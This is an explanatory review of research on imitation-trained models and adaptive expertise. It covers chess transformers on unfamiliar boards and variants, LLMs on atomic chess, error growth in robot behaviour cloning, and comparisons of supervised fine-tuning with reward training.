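The model still followed the rules of chess on most unfamiliar boards, making legal moves on at least 96% of them in every set except the most extreme, where the figure was 90%. All four illegal moves in the puzzles came from moving a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. The puzzles included 342 with a pinned piece, so the model usually handled pins correctly.

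A memorised list of moves cannot explain these results, since none of the boards were in the training data. As with addition, the model more likely learned the rules. A knight moves the same way whether there are two knights on the board or fifteen. But the result is limited evidence of adaptive expertise, because the rules were unchanged and the model only had to apply its knowledge of how pieces move, not change it.

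The model chose good moves less often on unfamiliar boards. It matched Stockfish's first choice on 56.3% of ordinary positions, but on only about 30% of positions of the kinds removed from its training data. The 56.3% is better than it looks, because a newer version of Stockfish matched the recorded best move on only 63% of a sample of 100 ordinary positions. The unfamiliar boards came mostly from late in the game, so the two sets of positions differ in more than familiarity.

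The puzzles are the exception, with a drop of less than 3 points. When Mészáros and colleagues required the whole winning sequence, accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 54.7%. They attribute this to Lichess puzzles normally having a single good move, while an ordinary position often has several and the engine's top choice is partly arbitrary.

Familiar tactics may be another reason. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a model with only 25 million parameters on 13 million puzzle positions and their best moves. It found the right move in 81.7% of 600 positions from new checkmate puzzles, easily beating a chess-trained language model with 3 billion parameters. A second version, trained on about 55,000 positions from games that an engine played against weaker versions of itself, found 2.2% of the right moves, and only 28% of its moves were legal. Tang attributes the difference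 mainly to the kind of position, but the second version also saw about 244 times fewer positions. Either way, the skill at puzzles came from practice on similar puzzles, and an extra queen may not change the decisive pattern.

In Chess960 starting positions, the model's play looked closer to habit. It mostly made the same two familiar first moves however the pieces were arranged, advancing the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of 959 arrangements (72%). Stockfish chose one of those moves in 28% of cases and varied its choices much more. The model's moves are not necessarily bad, since many first moves are acceptable, and its choice was among Stockfish's top three about half the time. A random choice would be among them about 15% of the time, since there are at most 20 legal first moves.

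On the boards full of knights and rooks, 2.0% is probably no better than chance. By a rough count, these boards have 65 to 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among the engine's top ten about 15% of the time. The model's move was among them 13.8% of the time. Agreement with the engine is a harsh measure here, because White is so far ahead that several moves may win equally easily. Even so, the model had learned how knights move but apparently not how to use fifteen of them effectively.

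### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Testing a model on single positions reveals little about its planning, so Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play complete games in three forms of chess. The third was Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. In a tournament for each form, the model played 100 games against each of five versions of Stockfish set to the lowest levels of its scale. Horde required a related engine, Fairy-Stockfish. They then put the model on the chess site Lichess to play any opponents it met there.

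| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Score against the weakened engines | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Place among the six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Relative rating in that tournament | +88 | −110 | −350 |
| Rating on Lichess | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players it outranked | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The relative ratings are set so that the six players in each tournament average zero. A rating of −110 means the model was weaker than the average of that group, and it cannot be compared with a Lichess rating or a human tournament rating.

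Against the engines, the model's rating fell by about 200 points and its score by 25 percentage points when it switched to Chess960. On Lichess its rating hardly changed. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents explain the difference. An engine chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of moves and comparing the resulting positions. This works equally well from any starting position, so the engines lose little in Chess960. People also rely on patterns and memorised openings, which are much less useful in Chess960. If both the model and its opponents get worse, the model's rating can stay the same.

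Research on human players makes this plausible. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) analysed 76,562 games, estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves, and found that stronger players know more of them. Studies of medicine, political science and experimental design reviewed in *No level up!* suggest that experts outside their speciality fall back on general methods and lose some of their advantage.

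But the Lichess result is too weak to show how large the human drop is. The model's rated games of ordinary chess were very fast, and only 14% were against people, with the rest against bots. In Chess960, 57% were against people. The two ratings also come from different groups of players, and the table shows that 1571 in Chess960 outranks fewer players than 1550 in ordinary chess. The model's Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041. A player rated 1571 should score about 6% against opponents at that level, but the model scored 30%, so either its opponents' ratings varied very widely or its own rating had not settled. Each rating is based on 100 games.

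The engine tournament is better controlled, but it may understate the effect of an unfamiliar starting position. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides, so the model never had to play the opening from a shuffled position. It still did much worse than in ordinary chess.

Horde was harder still for the model, which won 76 of its 500 tournament games, 31 as White and 45 as Black. Mészáros and colleagues give 76 as the number of wins for Black alone, but their table of wins and the overall score of 15% imply that it is the total. They think the model did better as Black because capturing pieces, usually a good idea in ordinary chess, is also how Black wins in Horde. If so, a habit learned from ordinary chess happened to suit Black's goal in Horde.

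The Horde test may also be unfair. The model receives a list of pieces and returns a move, so it cannot be told that Black now wins by capturing pawns, whereas a person reads the rules before playing. Schwartz and colleagues want tests to include a chance to learn. By that standard, this test measures only what carries over without instruction, and cannot show whether a model trained by imitation could use a new rule.

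The model also has a weakness unrelated to strategy. It sees only the current position, so it cannot tell when a position has occurred before and often drifts into a draw by repetition. On Lichess it drew 41% of its fast games of ordinary chess.

In all these results, the model copied moves from Stockfish, an engine that searches, so its training data reflected a lot of calculation that no human record contains. A model trained on human moves might do worse on unfamiliar boards and might also inherit people's shared mistakes. Copying the results of a search also does not teach the model to search, so it can often guess what Stockfish would conclude on a familiar board but has no procedure for working it out on a strange one. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, the 2026 conference version, has a more cautious title and summary. It describes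 the rule-following as robust and the strategic reasoning as more limited, which seems right.

### General language models on strange boards

Cash and Oppenheimer wrote about chatbots, which can at least read a new rule. However, commercial chatbots have also had reward training, so their results are harder to attribute to imitation.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) kept the rules fixed and varied how familiar the board was. It used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by ten random moves on each side, and 500 boards with pieces scattered at random. With little or no time for written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave illegal moves on 0.2%, 8.2% and 51.6% of these boards respectively, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%.

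The rules are the same on every board, so a player who has fully learned them should not break them more often because the position looks odd. Pleiss and colleagues rightly treat this as their strongest evidence. Some of Claude's failures have another explanation, though. On 200 of the random boards, it reasoned in prose, against the instructions, and hit the answer length limit. Without those boards, its illegal-move rate was still 54.3%.

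The chess model trained by Mészáros and colleagues did far better than the general language models, making legal moves on 90% of the strangest boards it was tested on. The tests used different boards, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the smaller chess model had seen half a billion positions written out in the same notation, while general language models have probably seen many more lists of moves than descriptions of boards. The amount and variety of relevant practice may matter more here than a model's general ability.

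When Pleiss and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 from minimal to moderate, its average loss per move on random boards fell by 65%. They measured loss in hundredths of a pawn and gave illegal moves the maximum penalty of 1,000. At moderate effort the model still lost about 299 per move on random boards, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, compared with 12 on familiar openings. It also wrote about five times as much text on the random boards. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that reasoning mainly helps a model exploit what it has memorised.

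That interpretation goes further than the data, because random boards are also harder. Many pieces are under attack, and a mistake does more damage. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and saw no human games, lost between 3.9 and 53.7 per move on the three kinds of board, which is also a large relative increase, though smaller than GPT-5's. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge the problem and had no human players for comparison. Human experts probably lose some of their skill on such boards too, but not all of it. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, note that chess experts remember even shuffled positions somewhat better than novices, apparently because small familiar groups of pieces still occur by chance.

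### A changed rule that the model can read

The test most similar to the two-square king uses atomic chess, in which every capture also destroys the pieces next to it. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) selected 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones, in which the best move under the ordinary rules is a severe blunder under the atomic rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves for these positions under both sets of rules. The design resembles Bilalić's chess problems in that the familiar idea is available and wrong, but it changes the rules rather than the board.

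Ordinary strategy is likely to fail in a variant. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan had programs with different strategic preferences play each other in seven chess variants. Six of the eleven features these programs could value helped in some games and hurt in others. The most important feature also differed in five of the seven variants.

In atomic chess, the language models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning as they did on the same positions under ordinary rules. The models were using the atomic rule, because their performance collapsed when Co and Konuganti left it out of the instructions. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the gap but did not close it.

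In its written reasoning, a model would work out correctly that the explosion made a move bad, and then play that move. Co and Konuganti call this error an unpropagated refutation. The model could apply the new rule to a single move but did not reliably use the result to choose what to play, and adaptive expertise requires both.

Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* uses positions where the ordinary and atomic rules conflict, to measure the worst case rather than the average. Its results therefore don't show how often the difference matters in ordinary use, and the difference was hidden when positions were not selected this way. A player with only the habits of ordinary chess would get through many atomic positions without harm, so a test that sampled positions at random could mistake those habits for adaptation.

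These results support part of what Cash and Oppenheimer predicted about chatbots. The models could use a rule they had just read, but they played much worse where it conflicted with ordinary chess. Atomic chess is an established variant played on Lichess, so the models' training data may have included some of its games, which would have made this test easier for them than the one with the two-square king. Co and Konuganti compared each model with its own play under ordinary rules, not with people. A chess master who had just learned about the explosions might also blunder on positions chosen because ordinary habits fail there, and only a test on the same 200 positions would show how often.

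## Robots trained on human demonstrations

In most of the chess tests, a model chose one move from a position it was given. A robot that pours water has to choose many actions in a row, and each action changes what its cameras record next. A copied skill therefore has to work despite the robot's own errors, and in new places, with new objects and on new tasks.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a person drives a kart around a track and always stays near the middle, so the recording contains no examples of steering back from the edge. When a model trained on this recording drifts a little, it gets a view of the track that wasn't in the training data. It is then more likely to steer badly and move further from the middle.

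Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the model errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, and a bad step adds at most 1 to the total loss. Over T steps, the model's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². The limit would be εT if an error affected only its own step, but one early error can cause errors at every later step.

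Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an exact formula for a simple case. Imagine a sequence with two possible values at each step, where the model works out each value from the one before. After an error it continues from the wrong value, and it stays wrong until a second error happens to correct the first. The expected number of wrong steps is

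T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives:

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if errors had no consequences (εT) | Expected mistakes in this example | Upper limit (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |

Doubling the length of the task multiplies the expected mistakes by about 3.7.

Ross and colleagues also measured the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a model copied a human driver on a track that floats in space. Training on more of the driver's laps did not reduce the number of times the model fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that jumped well before each obstacle. The model that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the program had never had to escape.

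### Asking the demonstrator for more labels

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A model first learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labelled states join the original data, a new model trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. In the kart game, the model almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

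DAgger's guarantee depends on how much loss one wrong action causes if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, the total loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a single mistake ruins the task, as when a robot drops a glass, the total loss can still grow with the square of the task's length.

The Mario model learned to get past the obstacles only because the planner had shown it what to do from those positions. DAgger widens a model's routine by adding the demonstrator's answers for situations missing from the original demonstrations. It does not test whether the model could have worked out a recovery itself.

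### Why the cost is not always quadratic

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth of error with task length is not inherent to behaviour cloning, although researchers had often treated it as if it were. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models use in pretraining.

The argument is simplest for an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. If a candidate model would depart from the expert at some point in at least 1% of the expert's runs, each new demonstration has at least a 1% chance of revealing the difference, so training on enough demonstrations almost certainly rules that model out. The remaining candidates match the expert throughout more than 99% of runs. In the other runs they lose at most the whole reward, which is at most T if each step is worth at most 1. The expected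 loss is therefore below 0.01 × T, which grows linearly with T. Ross and Bagnell's limit still holds when only the error rate per step is known, but Foster and colleagues also use the fraction of runs that contain any error.

Their result assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. For experts who act partly at random, the quadratic scaling can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues also expect that consulting the expert during training still helps in practice, for reasons that current theory doesn't describe well.

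Robots add a further difficulty because their actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that copying errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations can avoid this. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: predicting several actions at a time and exploring while collecting demonstrations. Exponential growth is the worst case, though. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker with continuous actions, its shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the walk.

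All of these results assume that the robot does the same task in training and in use. It takes experiments to find out whether a copied skill can adapt to a different task.

### New tasks from one demonstration

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Any2Act*, trained a two-armed mobile robot without rewards. They took a model that predicts video and trained it further on 1.2 million recordings of people operating the robot remotely, about 10,000 hours covering 10,000 tasks. Each training example paired two recordings of the same task, usually with different objects or rooms. The model received one as a demonstration and learned to produce the actions in the other. After training, the robot is given a single demonstration of a new task and tries to do the same task in its current scene, without any change to the model's parameters. Schwartz and colleagues wanted tests to include a chance to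 learn, and the demonstration provides one.

Ren and colleagues chose the twelve test tasks after they had frozen the training data. For each task, they inspected the 20 groups of training tasks with the most similar instructions and found none with the same goal and combination of objects. Six of the tasks recombine skills that the training data mostly covers, such as putting vegetables in a pot and then covering it. The other six need skills beyond the training data, such as handling a cloth bag or pouring with both arms. Every method made 100 attempts at each task, or 600 per set of six, in rooms that were new to it.

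Two of the competing models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, follow written instructions and had extra training on every test task. The other two, Zero-WAM and HOST, take a demonstration as input, as Any2Act does. The table shows success rates, with the number of demonstrations per task used for extra training in brackets.

| Model | Known skills in new combinations | Skills beyond the training data |
|---|---|---|
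| Any2Act | 57.5% (none) | 72.7% (20) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 47.5% (50) | 47.5% (50) |
| π0.5 | 43.0% (50) | 43.2% (50) |
| Zero-WAM | 19.7% (none) | 33.2% (20) |
| HOST | 15.7% (none) | 25.0% (20) |

The 57.5% success rate is the better evidence of flexibility, because the model saw each task only once and still beat two others that had practised each task 50 times. Success on individual tasks ranged from 38% to 77%. The 72.7% rate came after 20 practice demonstrations per task, so it does not mean that new skills were easier than new combinations. Ren and colleagues say that a single demonstration cannot supply a missing skill, and they give no score for the six new-skill tasks without the extra training. Their test therefore shows the model recombining known skills and learning new ones quickly from further examples, but not inventing a new procedure.

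Success on the new combinations depended heavily on the size of the training set. With 400 hours of recordings instead of 10,000, the success rate was 13.3%, and with 2,000 hours it was 32.3%. A version trained on all 10,000 hours but given only an instruction, with no demonstration, succeeded 13.7% of the time.

The model follows its demonstration even when the written instruction conflicts with it, though it should perhaps ask which one is right, as a person might. In a separate experiment with six tasks, Ren and colleagues found that success on the instructed task fell from 67.3% to 23.7% when the two conflicted. Training had encouraged this by sometimes leaving out the instruction so that the model would rely on the demonstration.

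Any2Act also has a way to limit the growth of errors. After a missed grasp, the object usually lies near where it started, so the scene resembles an earlier moment in the demonstration. A separate tracking program detects this and returns the model to that moment so the robot can try again. Without this step, the average success rate across all twelve tasks fell from 65.1% to 54.1%. The recovery step needs no recordings of failures, but Ren and colleagues designed it rather than having the model learn it.

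In another experiment, imitation training produced something close to routine expertise. Ren and colleagues wanted the robot to follow demonstrations from human videos and from a hand-held gripper. For each source they collected 200 pairs of recordings from 20 tasks. They either adjusted all the model's parameters or added small adapters that affect only how it reads the demonstration. The table shows success on tasks from this extra training, in new scenes, and on the six tasks that recombine known skills. Each cell gives the figure for human videos first, then the gripper.

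| Extra training | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% / 24.5% | 29.3% / 12.3% |
| All parameters | 58.3% / 78.0% | 9.3% / 13.5% |
| Adapters only | 62.8% / 75.5% | 49.3% / 46.3% |

Adjusting all the parameters and using adapters worked about equally well on the practised tasks, given the same data. Adjusting all the parameters left the robot almost unable to do new tasks, while the adapters kept much of its flexibility. Even with adapters, success was 13.5 points lower on new tasks than on practised ones for human videos, and 29.2 points lower for the gripper. These figures are rough because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. Nobody tested people on these tasks, but most adults could presumably put a lid on a pot nearly every time.

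### Reward training after one demonstration

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, also gave a robot one demonstration of each new task, but then let it practise alone. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the demonstration and froze it. A small additional network then learned to correct the frozen model's actions, with task success or failure as the only reward.

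In ten simulated tasks, the original model never succeeded. Copying the demonstration raised average success to 33.5%, and reward training raised it to 91.2%. When the robot instead kept imitating its own successful attempts, it reached only 39.0%. On a real two-armed robot, successes rose from 10 to 22 out of 30 attempts (15 on each of two tasks) after up to about six hours of practice, a large gain on a small sample.

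The demonstration was essential, because reward training that started from the original model stayed at 0% success. Verma describes the same cold start for language models. One demonstration was enough to get the robot to the right objects in roughly the right order, although it often failed to grasp them properly. Reward training then supplied the precise corrections. In one difficult moment that Kowshik and colleagues examined closely, the successful action was far from anything the copying model produced.

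Practice with rewards had made the demonstrated behaviour reliable near the original conditions, but the corrected skill was still narrow. Changes of colour, texture or wording did little harm. However, when Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, success on five tasks fell from 88.7% to 0%. When they replaced the target with a differently shaped object of the same kind, success on four other tasks fell from 92.5% to 29.0%, and most of the remaining successes came from a single task with a bowl. The robot failed with objects of a different kind. Starting it from gradually more varied positions during practice extended its range, but it still struggled when it needed a new way to grasp.

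### Variety or number of demonstrations

Hatano and Inagaki thought that natural variation in the material helps a learner become adaptive. The best-controlled test of this idea in robots is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which used over 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 attempts by real robots. It trained a separate model by behaviour cloning for each task, such as pouring water or putting a computer mouse on its pad, and tested each model in new places and with new objects.

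Robots kept improving when they were trained in more places and with more objects, but extra demonstrations in the same places with the same objects soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 combinations of a place and an object, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, about 50 per combination. Adding places helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. With 32 combinations and 50 demonstrations of each, the robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts on four tasks in new places with new objects. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

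This success also depended on an image-recognition network that had already been trained on a large collection of pictures. On pouring water, the models scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 with that earlier training, and 0.03 with the same network but without it. Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 places were enough only with the earlier training.

Other studies mostly found similar results. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) spread a fixed amount of data over 3 to 104 locations, and success in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. *EgoVerse* (2026) found that including more scenes in a fixed four hours of human video also helped, though it measured errors in predicted movements rather than a robot's success. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), increasing the number of training objects from 10 to 100 raised success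 on unseen objects from 27% to 42%, with little gain after about 75. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calls the advantage of diversity over volume the most consistent finding in this research, but adds that controlled studies are rare.

The kind of variety matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train π0.5 on between 1 and 144 simulated tasks of picking up household objects. Practice on a single task made the robot worse at picking up unfamiliar objects, while practice on many tasks raised success by up to 39 percentage points on unfamiliar objects and 58 points in unfamiliar scenes. Adding more kinds of object helped with both, but adding more scenes with one object hardly helped with new objects. A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, whereas a new object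 may need a different grasp. The gains were largest for objects that resembled the practised ones. For example, practice with spatulas made the robot better at picking up knives.

*Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that variety in the paths of demonstrators' movements helps imitation up to a point and then hurts it. Too much variety may hurt because a model that only copies cannot easily distinguish important differences between movements from accidental ones.

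The robot studies partly support Hatano and Inagaki's view of variation. It made skills hold up better when places and objects changed, while repetition under the same conditions added little. But most of these studies tested the same task with new materials, which a sufficiently broad routine can handle. Any2Act tested new tasks, but its comparison of 400 and 10,000 hours of recordings does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. Hatano and Inagaki's farmer also kept learning from each new season, but *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most research on how robots improve with data measures learning before the robot goes to work or improvement within a single attempt, and leaves out robots that keep building on their own experience from one task to the next.

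## Copying compared with learning from reward

Hatano and Inagaki's farmer sees how each season's crop turns out and changes the method accordingly. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who shared the 2024 Turing Award for it, thinks AI systems should learn the same way, from the results of their own actions. In his view, a model that copies people learns what people say rather than what happens. Researchers have since trained the same models by copying and by reward, and the outcome depends heavily on what the model copies.

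### Sutton's argument against imitation

Sutton argued in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a language model learns from text that records a situation and what somebody wrote next. The model can learn from this how a person would respond, but it never acts and finds out what follows. It also has no goal beyond matching the text, so nothing in the training marks one response as better than another.

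David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton propose an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect useful human data to run short in fields such as mathematics and science, and they want systems to learn from long streams of their own experience. The rewards should come from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. If a person judges each proposal in advance instead, the system cannot discover a good idea that the judge underrates. One of their main examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, still started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians before it produced about 100 million more by trial against a proof checker.

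In a 2026 talk reported by The Decoder, Sutton described discovery as a cycle in which a system tries many alternatives, evaluates each one and keeps those that succeed. He said generative models produce variants but lack, above all, evaluation. He accepts that a system that only mimics can be very useful if it is faster or cheaper than what it copies.

This criticism fits base models better than it fits current products. Reward training that uses a program to check the model's attempts does retain the successful ones, at least until training ends.

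### Imitation as a starting point

In the 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether imitation could at least provide a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this, arguing that starting knowledge has to be knowledge of something, and that a procedure without a goal has no standard for whether a response is right.

Replying in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel grants that a language model learns what a person was likely to say, but thinks the more useful question is whether this helps it learn from real results afterwards. He thinks it obviously does, because reward training has produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody could have got there by rewarding a model that knew nothing. He also compares two Go programs, AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which did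 not. Both became better than any person, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Patel concludes that human examples were unnecessary at that scale but did not prevent superhuman play.

Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts for one token. Suppose a model draws its next word from its own probabilities and receives a reward of 1 if the word matches the record. If it gives the recorded word a probability p, its expected reward is p. Raising p by a small amount d raises the expected reward by d and lowers the imitation loss, −ln p, by about d/p. Both methods therefore push the model in the same direction, but imitation pushes harder on unlikely words, 12.5 times harder when p is 0.08. If p is one in a million, the model learning from reward faces the cold start again, needing about a million draws on average to get its first reward, while imitation supplies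 the recorded word immediately.

Copying and learning from reward are equivalent only while the reward is for matching the record, which Sutton objects to. Summarizing Sutton's view, Patel adds that people also design the tasks used for reward training, so the model still depends on what people thought to teach it.

In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview with Oak Lab co-founders Sutton and Khurram Javed, Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, but he thinks that in practice people attached to human knowledge have neglected learning. He calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that scale with computation win over methods built on human knowledge. The models learned from the internet on an enormous scale, but the internet is finite.

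Javed accepts any amount of pretraining but objects that the model stops learning when people start to use it. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the 2025 interview suggested. Patel also lists the lack of continual learning as a basic gap, though he suspects that modest changes to current methods might fill it.

### A card game with a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) directly compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation training on examples, with reinforcement learning (RL).

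In their game, the player gets four cards and must write an expression that uses each card's number once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Every test hand contains at least one of them, so the player has to calculate with a card value larger than any in training. The instructions state the card values each time.

Suppose a player must make 24 from an ace, 3, king and 6, with the ace counting as 1. Under the training rule, the king counts as 10, so 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. If the king counts as 13, the same expression gives 33, but 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24. As in Luchins's jar problems, a player who repeats the practised solution fails even though another solution exists. The player must also notice that an instruction has changed.

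Both groups started from the same version of Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, after some initial imitation training on the game. One group continued to copy expert answers, which gave the card values and a correct formula but no working. The other learned from rewards, with up to five attempts at each hand, and received the checker's verdict after each attempt. A correct formula earned 5 points, a valid formula with the wrong result lost 1, and using other numbers or breaking the rules in other ways lost 2 or 3. Both groups used the same amount of computation.

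Under the changed rule, the shared starting model solved 11.5% of hands. Reward training raised this to 15.0%, while further copying lowered it to 3.4%. This ranking supports Sutton, but the reward-trained model still failed on 85% of hands. Chu and colleagues show the scores on the familiar rule only as curves.

The contrast was much larger in a navigation task, where models trained with compass directions such as "north" and "east" and were tested with "left" and "right". Before either kind of training, the model chose the correct step 80.8% of the time on this test. Reward training raised this to 91.8%, while further training by copying reduced it to 1.3%.

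The instructions for the card test may also have been confusing. In the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for the changed rule, the king counts as 13, but picture cards still count as 10 in the description of the answer format. If the real test prompts had the same contradiction, some of the failures came from the instructions.

The experiment also supports Patel. When Chu and colleagues applied reward training to the original model without imitation first, no run improved. The model wrote long, rambling responses, so it earned no rewards to learn from. But reward training also failed on the navigation task when it started from a version that had trained by imitation for too long. That version kept applying the old rule even after reward training.

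### Copying the working as well as the answer

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment with two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and varied what the models copied. In some runs the examples contained worked reasoning, and in others the picture cards had various values, such as 8 or 9, which the instructions stated each time. The table shows the share of hands solved under the familiar rule, the share solved under the rule with 11, 12 and 13, and the drop in percentage points.

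| Training | Qwen | Drop | Llama | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying answers only | 61% → 6% | 55 | 71% → 0% | 71 |
| Copying answers, varied card values | 78% → 7% | 71 | 82% → 6% | 76 |
| Copying worked reasoning | 95% → 86% | 9 | 96% → 86% | 10 |
| Copying worked reasoning, varied card values | 96% → 89% | 7 | 97% → 89% | 8 |
| Reward training | 93% → 80% | 13 | 92% → 76% | 16 |

Copying answers produced something close to pure routine expertise. Lin and colleagues checked this with a trick test, in which the instructions announced new card values but the checker kept using the old ones. The Llama model trained to copy answers scored 68%, almost the same as its 71% under the familiar rule, so it was ignoring the instruction. The instruction had been identical in every training example, and a model can reach a low loss without using text that never changes. The Qwen model scored only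 1% on the trick test, so its failures must have a different cause.

Training on varied card values made the models use the rule. Llama's success rate when picture cards counted as 5 rose from 0% to 64%. But variety alone barely helped when picture cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, because the models also had to calculate with larger numbers, and examples without working did not show how. Examples with worked reasoning helped with both the rule and the arithmetic. Models trained by imitation can therefore adapt to this change of rule if the examples include the method as well as the result.

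The imitating models copied worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, whose skill had already been strengthened by reward training on the same game, so the result does not show that copying people would have worked as well. The reward group also began with a short period of copying the same reasoning. For each method, Lin and colleagues reported the version with the best average score on these tests, which somewhat inflates all the scores. Neither they nor Chu and colleagues tested people, so it is unclear how much of the remaining drop comes from harder arithmetic.

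Training a model to copy worked reasoning in one subject can also improve it in others. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to copy about 20,000 long mathematical solutions written by a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model had improved only slightly in science and programming and had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming. Performance on several tests fell before it recovered, so researchers who stop training early can wrongly conclude that copying does not transfer.

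Training the model to copy reasoning about Countdown, a simple number game, also raised its science score, to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up general procedures, such as checking a step and going back after a mistake. Weaker models benefited less and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its method. The corresponding 8-billion-parameter model's programming score rose only from 29.1% to 31.0%.

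Comparisons of imitation and reward training have often given the reward-trained model more material to learn from. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a setup in which the reward-trained model learned from eight attempts per mathematics question, while the imitating model saw one correct solution. Reward training raised the average score on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, more than copying one solution per question did. The gap disappeared when the imitating model received as many attempts as the reward-trained one, about 138,000. About 98,000 of these ended in a wrong answer, but they may have contained useful steps.

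Copying a mixture of attempts, 10% of them from a stronger model, did better than reward training, but again most of the copied attempts came from the reward-trained model itself. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which small datasets miss. This resembles the robot results, where variety helped more than repetition.

### Success in k attempts

If models can acquire a skill by copying a reward-trained model, it matters where that model got the skill. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model mostly had the skill before reward training started.

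They use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 2% in one attempt and 99.4% in 256. The example below uses invented numbers to show how reward training can raise one score and lower the other.

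| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

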